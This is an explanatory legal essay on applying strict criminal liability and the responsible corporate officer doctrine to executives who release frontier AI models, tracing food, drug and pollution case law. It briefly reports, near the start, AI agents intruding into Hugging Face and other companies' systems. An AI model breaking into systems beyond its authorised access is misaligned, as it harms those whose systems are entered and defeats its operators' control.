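# Strict criminal liability for executives who authorize frontier AI releases

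## Crimes without proof of intent, and why they are proposed for AI executives

Under strict criminal liability, a person can be convicted for a prohibited act or result without proof that they intended it or knew of it. In a few areas of American law, mainly food, drugs and pollution, courts can convict a company's senior officers on that basis for violations that others in the company committed. It is an open question whether the same rule suits executives who release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it, as an online service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No country or state is known to apply strict criminal liability to the decision to release a model.

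The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI agents have begun doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed intrusions by their own systems. The frontier AI laws American states have passed so far place their duties and fines on companies.

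### The guilty mind

Most crimes require both a wrongful act or omission and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains the usual grades of mens rea to practising lawyers, starting with the highest. A person acts willfully if they know the facts and intend to do something the law forbids. They act knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if they do not know the law. They act recklessly if they see a serious risk and go ahead anyway. A person who deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as having known them.

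An executive who reads a test report showing that a model will coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and releases the model anyway, is at least reckless. If a subordinate hid the report and the executive never saw it, the executive has probably committed no crime under the ordinary rule. Under strict liability, what the executive knew does not affect guilt, though a judge might still weigh it at sentencing.

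Criminal law ordinarily requires proof of intent. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson called this rule "universal and persistent in mature systems of law" and compared it to a child's protest of "But I didn't mean to."

Strict liability is much less controversial in tort, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Senator Josh Hawley put the idea in lay terms at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Somebody has to bear the loss after an accident, and it can be sensible to put it on the business that created the risk, even if the business did nothing wrong. Workers' compensation works this way. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the penalty is a fine or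 prison, and the victim may receive nothing. A conviction also marks the defendant as a wrongdoer. Arguing that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause is therefore not enough to justify punishing anyone.

The stigma of a conviction depends partly on its grade. In US federal law, a felony is a crime for which the statute allows more than one year in prison, whatever sentence the judge imposes, and a misdemeanour is a lesser crime. Jackson quoted the legal historian Frederic Maitland, who wrote that "felony" is "as bad a word as you can give to man or thing."

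It also matters whether prosecutors charge the company or individuals, because a court can fine a company but cannot jail it, and the shareholders bear the fine. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford itself with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives had known of the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. In the case against the classified-ads site Backpage, prosecutors charged individuals. Two officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial, but Just Security stresses how much evidence of purpose the prosecutors had: staff had edited prostitution ads to get them past moderation and coached the advertisers.

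The rule proposed for AI would hold an officer criminally liable for the company's violation. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this kind of liability for adulterated and misbranded drugs in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 does the reverse, making companies liable for crimes their senior managers commit, according to the New Law Journal.

### How crimes without a guilty mind arose

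In 1814 an English court held that a seller of impure food was guilty only if he knew it was impure. In 1846, however, a man was held liable for possessing adulterated tobacco even though he had no reason to suspect the adulteration. Baron Parke reasoned that officers who had to prove knowledge "would be very seldom able to do so." Twenty years later a court held a quarry owner, perhaps the closest of these defendants to a modern chief executive, liable for refuse that his workmen had tipped into a river, although he took no active part in the business and did not know about the dumping.

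American courts followed in 1849, when a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be convicted of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts applied the same rule to milk dealers in the 1860s. In *Morissette*, Jackson cited these cases and traced them to industrial machinery, fast traffic, crowded cities and mass-produced goods: "Wide distribution of goods became an instrument of wide distribution of harm." According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the theory behind using criminal law rather than relying on private lawsuits was that industrial harm had become too great for any tort system to compensate adequately.

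The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922), in which prosecutors had charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaf without the official order form that a 1914 statute required. The indictment did not allege that the sellers knew what the drugs were, so the trial court dismissed it. The Supreme Court reinstated it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft read the statute as requiring every dealer to find out "at his peril" whether the goods fell under the ban. He wrote that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and had preferred to protect the buyers. He thought Congress had probably also considered that the seller was well placed to find out and that knowledge is hard to prove. Taft also rejected the argument that punishing someone who is ignorant of the facts violates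 due process.

At least at first, these reasons were used to justify only small penalties. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York upheld fines on landlords and employers who had unintentionally broken housing and labour rules. But in 1918 he noted that the fines were "moderate in amount" and expressly left open whether the state could imprison people for unintentional violations.

The law professor Francis Sayre gave this class of crimes its usual name in a 1933 article, "Public Welfare Offenses." *Punishment without culpability* recounts that Sayre sorted many cases into eight groups, including illegal liquor sales, impure food and drugs, misbranded goods, narcotics and traffic violations, and saw in them a shift away from settling "individual guilt." But he wrote that crimes carrying prison sentences ordinarily require proof of guilty intent, and that a law inflicting substantial punishment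 on morally innocent people would outrage the community so much that it could not be enforced.

In *Morissette*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited when courts can treat a statute's silence about intent as removing the need to prove it. Morissette, a scrap collector, trucked three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings off an Air Force bombing range in Michigan in 1948 and sold them for $84. He took them in daylight and told investigators everything, including that he had thought the casings abandoned. The trial judge ruled that his belief was no defence, because the casings lay on someone else's property, and presumed intent from the taking itself. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the statute on converting government property did not mention criminal intent. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson reasoned that theft had always required intent, so Congress's silence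 did not remove the requirement, though silence might do so in a new regulatory statute like the one in *Balint*.

Four decades later, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the class further in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police had found a rifle altered to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and Staples said he had never known the rifle could fire that way. The Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that guns are dangerous, but so many Americans lawfully own them that owning one does not put a person on notice of strict regulation. He took the long sentence as a further sign that Congress had not meant to drop the mens rea requirement. Thomas did not adopt a rule excluding all felonies from the class, and he cited *Balint* as authority against one.

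In *Staples*, Thomas also called "strict liability" a misnomer for these crimes, because the defendant must at least know that the item is dangerous. Someone who ships acid honestly believing it is distilled water is not guilty. This requirement would protect few AI executives, because a company that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons can hardly claim it had no idea the product might be dangerous.

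### The marks of a public-welfare offence

Jackson declined to give "a closed definition" of the class, and nobody has supplied one since. Later lists overlap without matching. H2O's *Public Welfare Offenses (Sayre)*, a teaching text, has five items, including that the crime comes from a statute and not from the common law. The criminal-law text *General Principles* has a similar five, with a warning that courts do not apply them consistently. For a rule aimed at executives, five marks do most of the work:

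1. Widespread danger. The activity can hurt many people who have no practical way to protect themselves. Actual injury is unnecessary: many of these crimes consist in creating a risk.
2. A regulated trade. Anyone who enters the business should expect strict rules, and so has fair warning.
3. A defendant placed to prevent the harm. Jackson's version was that the accused could usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect of someone in that position.
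4. A light penalty, typically a fine or a short jail term.
5. Little stigma. A conviction does no grave damage to the person's reputation.

The reasons to impose strict liability are that the activity is dangerous, the trade is regulated, and the defendant has the power to prevent harm. Blameless people will sometimes be convicted under such a rule, but the light penalty and small stigma make that tolerable.

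The marks are mostly guides for reading statutes that do not mention intent, and they are weak as constitutional limits. Jackson accepted that a clear command from Congress would bind the courts, and Thomas noted that Congress could still expressly remove the mens rea requirement from the gun statute. According to *Punishment without culpability*, the Supreme Court has sometimes tried to enforce a culpability principle through the Constitution and then retreated. A legislature could therefore probably write a strict offence for AI executives that lacked several of the marks, but the offence would have much less support from the tradition.

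### From a warehouse to a released model

The case for applying such a rule to AI executives begins with Baron Parke's problem, the difficulty of proving knowledge. Generative AI is unpredictable even to its makers, and Just Security argues that this arguably shields developers from any crime that requires knowledge or willfulness. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver instead. Dropping the mens rea requirement would mean prosecutors no longer had to prove knowledge or willfulness. The Third Circuit accepted this kind of reasoning in *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943) for adulterated food and drugs, where injury could be widespread and guilty knowledge hard to prove. But with AI, knowledge may be hard to prove because executives hide it or because nobody had it. If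 nobody could have foreseen what a model would do, the executive was not well placed to prevent it either, and one of the better reasons for strict liability no longer applies.

The other argument is that personal liability would give executives a stronger incentive to prevent harm. Tsetis (2026), the author of *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI*, co-founded a supplement company and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He writes that personal exposure made him worry about risks that were not on any safety checklist, while corporate fines for AI companies are "just another line item." Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that executives would add safeguards if they faced criminal charges whenever their systems broke the law.

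Few current proposals clearly amount to strict criminal liability for officers. Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who know of serious risks and release anyway, or who ignore their safety teams. This is a fault standard, and he leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. Slabe proposes a new offence for companies. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill faces resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for AI regulation as at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Sanders (2026), the Vermont senator, came closest to the strict rule in a social-media post that urged, "Prosecute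 CEOs when their products break the law," without mentioning what the CEO knew.

Two imagined cases show how far the old rule would have to extend to cover AI executives. In the first, rats get into a warehouse belonging to a large grocery company. Nobody falls ill, but the law forbids storing food in such conditions, so the company has already broken it when an inspector finds the droppings. The company's president has never visited the building but had the authority to pay for traps and replace the manager. (The Supreme Court upheld a conviction on facts much like these in *United States v. Park* in 1975.) Ways to keep rats out of a warehouse are well known. If the penalty is a fine, the president's career will probably survive.

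In the second case, the chief executive of an AI company approves the release of a frontier model. The staff have followed the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what must be done before release, and have found nothing alarming. Eight months later, a small group gets around the model's safeguards and uses its advice, along with much else, to make a pathogen that kills several hundred people.

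The danger here is greater than anything in the food cases. The trade is regulated, though only recently and lightly. It is less clear that the executive was in a position to prevent the deaths. Refusing the release would have kept this model out of the group's hands, but to be certain of preventing such deaths, an executive would have to refuse every release, which is more than the care Jackson had in mind. The penalty and the stigma do not fit at all. A moderate fine would look absurd after hundreds of deaths, and the sentences under discussion for AI are already long. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports on one for people who press ahead with superintelligence. A conviction for helping to cause a massacre would also damage a reputation about as badly as any conviction could.

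The gap exists largely because the grocery president answers for a condition that an inspector can see and the company can correct before anyone is hurt, while the AI executive answers for a catastrophe that other people chose to bring about. A legislature could narrow the gap by making the AI executive's crime more like the grocery president's, such as releasing a model without tests that the law requires. The executive in the second case, whose staff ran all their tests, might then have committed no offence.

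## How an officer is convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets a court convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a company's violation and did not do so. Lawyers also call it the Park doctrine, after United States v. Park, in which a grocery chain's president was convicted over food exposed to rodents in a company warehouse. Judges derived the doctrine from a food and drug statute that does not mention corporate officers.

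### The statute

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 lists prohibited acts separately from their penalties. Section 331 prohibits both the listed acts and "the causing thereof." The acts include shipping an adulterated or misbranded drug across state lines, and doing anything that leaves food adulterated while it is held for sale after such a shipment. Food counts as adulterated if it was stored in insanitary conditions where filth may have got into it, even if none did.

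Under the U.S. Code's *§ 333. Penalties*, anyone who violates section 331 faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The text for this misdemeanour contains no word such as "knowingly" or "willfully." The crime becomes a felony, with a maximum of three years and $10,000, if the person meant to defraud or mislead or already has a conviction under the same section. The Food and Drug Administration's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), a guide for the agency's staff, points out that the prosecutor does not have to prove intent to convict a repeat offender of the felony. An officer could therefore become a felon through two violations without having known of either, even though light penalties helped to justify public-welfare offences.

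The Act also exempts people from the misdemeanour penalties for shipping adulterated or misbranded goods if they received the goods in good faith, with a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods were neither. A dispute over this clause led to the first major case on officers' liability.

### Dotterweich and the "responsible share"

*United States v. Dotterweich*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1943, began when prosecutors charged a drug wholesaler, the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, and its president and general manager, Dotterweich, with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

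An appeals court threw out the conviction. It reasoned that normally only the business would obtain a supplier's guaranty, and that Congress was unlikely to have made an employee's guilt depend on whether the employer had one. The court therefore concluded that the "person" who could commit the crime was the business, unless the company was a sham its owner was hiding behind.

The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a company can act only through people, and that the law had traditionally treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanour as equally guilty. Officers had been liable under the 1906 food and drug law, and Congress had passed the 1938 Act to toughen that law. If courts could punish only companies, some manufacturers would keep treating fines as what a House committee had called a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate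 business."

Under Frankfurter's test, everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws" commits the crime. He admitted that this could be hard on people who had no idea anything was wrong. He refused to say which employees had such a share, or even to give examples, calling the attempt "too treacherous." A clerk who packs the boxes also furthers the shipment, and Frankfurter relied on the good sense of prosecutors, the guidance of trial judges and the judgment of juries to protect such people from conviction.

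Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, noted that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He thought it wrong to impute guilt to such a person without a clear command from Congress, and he found none. The Senate's version of the 1906 law had made the responsible officer punishable for the company's violation, but the final law did not. Early drafts of the 1938 Act had covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, but Congress deleted that clause too. A Senate report on one draft had explained that the clause would not reach an officer who merely told subordinates to do lawful work that they then did unlawfully, so the majority had adopted a wider rule than the one Congress dropped.

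Murphy's argument about the drafts seems stronger than Frankfurter's. Frankfurter replied that Congress had cut superfluous words for brevity, but he was discussing a different sentence, about when a company is responsible for its agents. Murphy's objection would not apply to a new AI statute, because a legislature can specify which officers are liable.

### Park and the warehouses

Dotterweich's company was small enough that he might have inspected its shipments himself. The defendant in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) was the chief executive of Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses.

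In April 1970 the FDA wrote to John Park about rodents nesting among the flour in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings throughout the basement and a gnawed bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors went back in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts, four from the first inspection and one from the second. Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial.

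Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. After the January letter, he had consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would fix the problem. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he conceded that mostly the same people ran sanitation in both cities, that the system "wasn't working perfectly," and that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company."

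The trial judge told the jury that Park could be guilty even if he had not taken part or consciously done wrong. The jury had to decide whether his job gave him "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation" behind the charges, and his being president did not by itself require a guilty verdict. Park's lawyer complained that this left "responsible relationship" undefined. The judge answered that *Dotterweich* had left it undefined, and that he disagreed with that decision but would follow it. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and his fine was $50 for each.

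The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial, holding that due process required the jury to find some "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and restored the conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act gives responsible officers a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place to ensure that none occur. He conceded that these demands were "perhaps onerous," but thought the public had a right to make them of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

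Burger's account partly answers Murphy's complaint that the doctrine makes one person guilty of another's act. On that account, Park's crime was his own failure to run a company that kept rats out, even though his employees were the ones who let them in.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by two others. He thought the judge's instructions were circular because they amounted to telling the jurors, "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty." He agreed that the penalty was light, but noted that the same instructions could support a felony conviction in a later case.

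### What each side has to prove

Burger's opinion sets out what the prosecutor must establish, beyond a reasonable doubt:

1. A predicate violation, meaning the company's own breach of the law. In *Park* this was food held for sale in conditions that made it adulterated, and Park did not seriously contest it. Prosecutors do not need a conviction of the company: they never got one from Dotterweich's jury.
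2. The officer's authority. The officer's position must have carried the responsibility and the power to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly. At Park's trial an Acme lawyer read out the bylaw that gave the chief executive "general and active supervision" of the business. Several people in one company can have this authority at the same time.
3. The officer's failure to use it. This usually takes little extra evidence. If the violation happened and the officer had the power to stop it, the failure more or less follows.

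Together these make a prima facie case, which is enough to support a conviction if the defence does not rebut it. The prosecutor does not have to show that the officer knew of the violation, ordered it or was present when it happened.

The officer can raise the impossibility defence by claiming to have been "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. The officer must produce some evidence of powerlessness but does not have to convince the jury of it. The prosecutor must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. On paper this is generous to the defendant, who can win by raising a reasonable doubt.

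It is hard to define when an officer is powerless. Burger wrote that the Act demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible." The jury has to judge the officer's power in light of the duty to set up preventive measures. It would not have helped Park to show that he could not have caught a particular mouse in Baltimore from his office in Philadelphia, because he could have changed the system for keeping warehouses clean. Burger added in a footnote that even if no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 stores, one might still be able to maintain elementary sanitation in 16 warehouses.

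Delegation is therefore not a defence in itself, though it may still matter to a jury. Burger acknowledged that jurors "may demand more than corporate bylaws" before they convict, so he approved the use of the 1970 letter about Philadelphia. Park had testified that he had good reason to trust his subordinates, but the letter showed that he already had notice that their work could fail.

*Park* recognises an impossibility defence for officers who were powerless to prevent a violation, but it gives no example of the defence succeeding. Park's lawyer never asked the judge to instruct the jury on powerlessness, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether Park's evidence would have entitled him to that instruction.

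### Strict liability or a demanding kind of negligence

Lawyers still disagree about whether *Park* imposes strict liability or requires negligence, meaning that the officer took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have.

The two readings would probably lead to different verdicts in the following case. The president of a grocery company hires a reputable pest-control firm, reads its reports and sends an independent inspector to every warehouse twice a year. The firm falsifies a report, and rats get into one warehouse between inspections. Monthly inspections would have caught them, but no other grocery company inspects monthly. The president is probably innocent if the crime requires negligence, but probably guilty if impossibility is the only excuse, since nothing prevented monthly inspections.

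Much of the *Park* opinion supports the strict reading. It does not list unreasonable behaviour by the officer among the things the prosecutor must prove. The Supreme Court refused to require "wrongful action," and it approved a jury instruction that did not mention care. The FDA also takes this view, and tells staff in its manual that they can seek a misdemeanour conviction "without proof that the corporate official acted with intent or even negligence." The manual is only the agency's opinion, but the agency helps decide whom to prosecute.

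Burger also mentioned that the Senate had voted in 1948 to limit the crime to violations committed willfully or through gross negligence, and that a conference of the two houses had removed the change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Congress that declined to require gross negligence, which is extreme carelessness, might still have expected prosecutors to show ordinary carelessness.

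However, Burger also wrote that a responsible share in a violation "imports some measure of blameworthiness." He borrowed from *Morissette* the idea that such laws punish "neglect where the law requires care," and repeated Jackson's remark that reasonable care would usually prevent the violation. "This is the language of negligence, and I agree with it," Stewart wrote of these passages. He objected that nobody had told the jury this. Burger did not say in his opinion that Stewart had misread it.

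In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld jail terms for two egg-company executives over a salmonella outbreak and held that they need not have known of the violation. The lead opinion nevertheless called them "liable for negligently failing to prevent" the outbreak, according to Iowa Appeals, a site that covers the state's appeals. According to LexPlug's study guide *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, a second judge agreed to the sentences only because he read *Park* as requiring negligence and thought the executives had been negligent. The third judge dissented because he saw no proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the executives' appeal in May 2017.

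The strict reading seems closer to what *Park* requires. Burger's word "blameworthiness" does not add anything for the prosecutor to prove, because he went on to say that the duty itself supplies the measure of culpability. On this reading, an officer who could have prevented a violation and did not is already blameworthy. The negligence reading is also defensible, and judges have more reason to adopt it when the sentence includes prison. The Court did not have to choose between the two readings in Park's own case, because a chief executive who gets a letter about rats in one warehouse and leaves largely the same people in charge of the others looks careless by most standards.

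### Pollution laws that name the officer

Congress later wrote the doctrine into pollution statutes. The criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer," and Congress added similar words to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Neither law defines the term, so courts relied on *Dotterweich* and *Park* to interpret it.

Thomas Iverson, the defendant in the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Iverson* (1998), founded CH2O, a company that sold industrial chemicals in drums and cleaned the drums for reuse. The cleaning produced wastewater with too much metal for the local sewer authority, which refused three times to accept it. For several years Iverson dumped the wastewater himself or had employees dump it, on the company's land and into sewer drains at his home and at an apartment complex he owned. The company then paid others to dispose of it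 for a while. In 1992 Iverson bought a warehouse with a sewer connection, and the company began cleaning drums there and emptying the wastewater into the sewer without a permit.

By then Iverson had officially retired, though he still gave orders and the company still listed him as president in state filings. He argued that an officer is "responsible" only if he actually controls the activity that causes the pollution or if the company has expressly assigned him to oversee it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that authority to control the activity was enough, even if the officer never used it. It reasoned that Congress had presumably accepted the Supreme Court's version of the doctrine, because it rewrote the Act's criminal provisions in 1987, twelve years after *Park*, without changing the officer clause.

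A defendant does not need an official title to be convicted. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes the case of James Hong, who controlled a wastewater company in Virginia while posing as only a lender to it. He had an accountant prepare memos from a board of directors that did not exist. He refused to pay for new filter material, and employees began sending untreated waste into the city sewer. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that liability depends on whether a person's relationship to the company makes it "appropriate to hold him criminally liable" for failing to prevent the violation. This test seems about as circular as the instruction Stewart criticised, though Hong was an easy case.

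The water cases, then, define who can be guilty at least as broadly as *Park* does, but they differ greatly in what the officer must have known. The Clean Water Act felony applies to a person who "knowingly violates" the Act, so Iverson's jury had to find that he knew employees were discharging pollutants into the sewer, and that he had the authority and capacity to stop them and failed to. The Ninth Circuit explained that the doctrine spared the government only from proving that Iverson had personally discharged the waste or caused its discharge. The government still had to prove that he knew what the material was.

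The Ninth Circuit (2015) held a man named Caldwell liable as a responsible corporate officer for his assistant's act of pouring waste into a sewer. But the evidence that he knew the waste was a pollutant was about Caldwell himself. Employees testified to what he knew, and he had taken steps to conceal what he was doing.

Two earlier appeals decisions, issued ten days apart in 1991, had differed on whether an officer's position could substitute for proof of a mental state. In *United States v. Brittain*, the Tenth Circuit suggested that a court could attribute an employee's willfulness or negligence to a responsible officer from the officer's position alone. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.*, a case about transporting contaminated soil, the First Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors that being a responsible officer could conclusively establish knowledge.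 The court said that when a crime requires knowledge, official responsibility "is not an adequate substitute" for proof of that knowledge.

The First Circuit's view is more likely to be the law. Hartman and De Monaco (1993), in *The Present Use of the Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, point out that the remark in *Brittain* was unnecessary to the decision, because the defendant had watched raw sewage flow out of a city plant and told the plant's supervisor not to report it. One of them had recently left a senior post at the Justice Department and the other still prosecuted environmental crimes there. They were answering critics who accused the department of using the doctrine to avoid proving knowledge, so they had an interest in making the department sound restrained. Still, they wrote that the department had not followed *Brittain*, and the jury instructions in *Iverson* are consistent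 with that.

Prosecutors can prove an officer's knowledge without a confession or an incriminating email. Hartman and De Monaco explain that jurors may infer it from the officer's duties together with other facts, such as earlier warnings. But the jurors must be free to decide that the officer did not know.

The doctrine therefore attaches to crimes that differ widely in what the prosecutor has to prove about the officer's mind:

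| Federal crime | State of mind to be proved | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drug misdemeanour | None | 1 year |
| Food and drug felony, after a prior conviction | None | 3 years |
| Food and drug felony, first conviction | Intent to defraud or mislead | 3 years |
| Clean Water Act misdemeanour | Negligence | 1 year |
| Clean Water Act felony, first conviction | Knowledge of the facts | 3 years |

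Putting the words "responsible corporate officer" into an AI statute would not necessarily create strict liability. Suppose a law required certain safety tests before the release of a frontier model, and a subordinate hid from the chief executive that the staff had skipped them. If the law punished any release without the tests, a court following *Park* could convict the chief executive, unless the evidence left a reasonable doubt about whether they had the power to prevent the violation. If the law punished only a knowing release without the tests, the court would have to acquit the chief executive, despite their full authority over the release.

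## Who has been prosecuted, and what punishment followed

John Park received a $250 fine, and Dotterweich received a $1,500 fine and 60 days of probation. Early defendants occasionally fared worse. In the 1943 *Greenbaum* case, a company president got three months in prison for shipping adulterated eggs. Penalties have become much heavier since 2007. Judges have sent several executives to prison on convictions that required no proof of knowledge, and the government barred three others for years from work that depends on federal health money.

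Prosecutions under the Park doctrine are "relatively rare", according to the law firm Liskow (2017), which also noted that federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department in Washington before bringing one. There seems to be no reliable count of them since 1975. They are hard to count because the doctrine is a way of proving a crime, not a separate crime. An officer who personally mislabels a drug and an officer who fails to stop the mislabelling can plead guilty under the same section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA publishes a running list of its criminal cases but does not sort them by legal theory. The entries from 2023 to January 2026 are mostly about counterfeit drugs, fraud, and nurses tampering with painkillers.

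The same list includes a modern counterpart to Park's case. In February 2024 the discount chain Family Dollar pleaded guilty over a rodent-infested warehouse and agreed to pay $41.675 million. The list includes no charges against any of the company's officers.

In 1976 an FDA official said that the agency generally did not recommend prosecuting a company without also charging the people responsible, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *7th Annual Eric M. Blumberg Memorial Lecture*. But prosecutors used the responsible corporate officer doctrine sparingly for decades because they feared that overuse would make judges look at it more closely, says Paul Hyman, a former FDA lawyer, in Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011). Most defendants received only probation. In 2011 the FDA toughened its policy after a government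 report criticised its oversight of criminal investigations.

### Purdue Frederick: a misdemeanour and a 12-year ban

Purdue Frederick was convicted of fraudulently misbranding the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 three of its officers, Friedman, Goldenheim and Udell, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible corporate officers. According to Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2010), a summary of the litigation that followed, they admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the misbranding and failed to do so for five and a half years. They did not admit to knowing about it. Their lawyer later told an appeals court that there was no evidence they had known, but no jury examined that claim because they had pleaded guilty.

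None of the three went to prison. They gave up $34.5 million between them, and the company paid about $600 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, then excluded the men from federal health care programmes for 20 years, later reduced to 12. A drug company that sells to those programmes can hardly employ an excluded person as an executive. The trial court that upheld the exclusion pointed out that the men could still work for companies that take no government money. Their lawyer replied that the exclusion had "effectively ended" their careers.

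The exclusion went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Friedman v. Sebelius*. *Appeals court upholds HHS's exclusion of former Purdue execs* (BioCentury, 2012) reports that the judges ruled two to one that HHS could exclude people for a fraud-related misdemeanour even if the conviction rested only on their position. *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder, 2012) explains that the court also found the choice of 12 years arbitrary and capricious and sent the case back. HHS therefore has to justify the length of an exclusion.

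The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the traditional defence of strict criminal liability, which is that the penalties are light and a conviction carries little stigma. Congress capped the prison term for the misdemeanour at a year, but the cap does not limit what another agency can do because of the conviction. Anyone drafting an AI offence would have to decide whether a conviction should also bar the officer from running an AI company or from government contracts. Such a ban could easily matter more to a wealthy chief executive than the sentence.

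### Synthes: prison for an illegal trial

Synthes, a medical-device company, ran an illegal test of a bone-cement product on surgical patients. Three of the patients died during surgery, and the government claimed that the company tried to cover up what it had done. Insurance Journal reports that three former executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour without admitting that they knowingly broke the law. In November 2011 they received prison terms of five to nine months.

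This case is a poor example of punishing an executive for what subordinates did in secret, because the trial court found that one of the men, Higgins, had "personally participated in the decisions to proceed with unauthorized clinical trials." FDA Law Blog, written by defence lawyers at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, said the sentencing hearings suggested that prosecutors in a Park case might try to prove fraud at sentencing.

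### The DeCosters and the salmonella outbreak

The fullest account of how a judge decides such a sentence is the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until the autumn of 2010. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, and in 2009 they hired two of the same consultants for Iowa. But until July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought from it, and that sample was negative. Until a federal rule took effect that July, no law required the company to test eggs after a positive result in the barns.

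The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. FDA inspectors visited Quality Egg in August and found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Investigators also learned that the company had falsified records and that employees had bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs. The company's food-safety plan said that it tested its flocks for salmonella, but it had never done so. The AI equivalent would be a safety framework that describes tests the company never runs.

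Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies, bribery and selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud, and to the misdemeanour of shipping adulterated eggs. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour. Prosecutors conceded that they had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated, and the DeCosters admitted that they had enough authority to detect and correct the problem. The DeCosters also agreed that the judge could find further facts for sentencing by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

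Judge Mark Bennett found that the company's safety procedures were "egregious," that the DeCosters had ignored positive tests, and that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors. He concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive." He sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The fines were well above the Act's own limit, but a general sentencing law allows them for a misdemeanour of this grade that does not cause a death.

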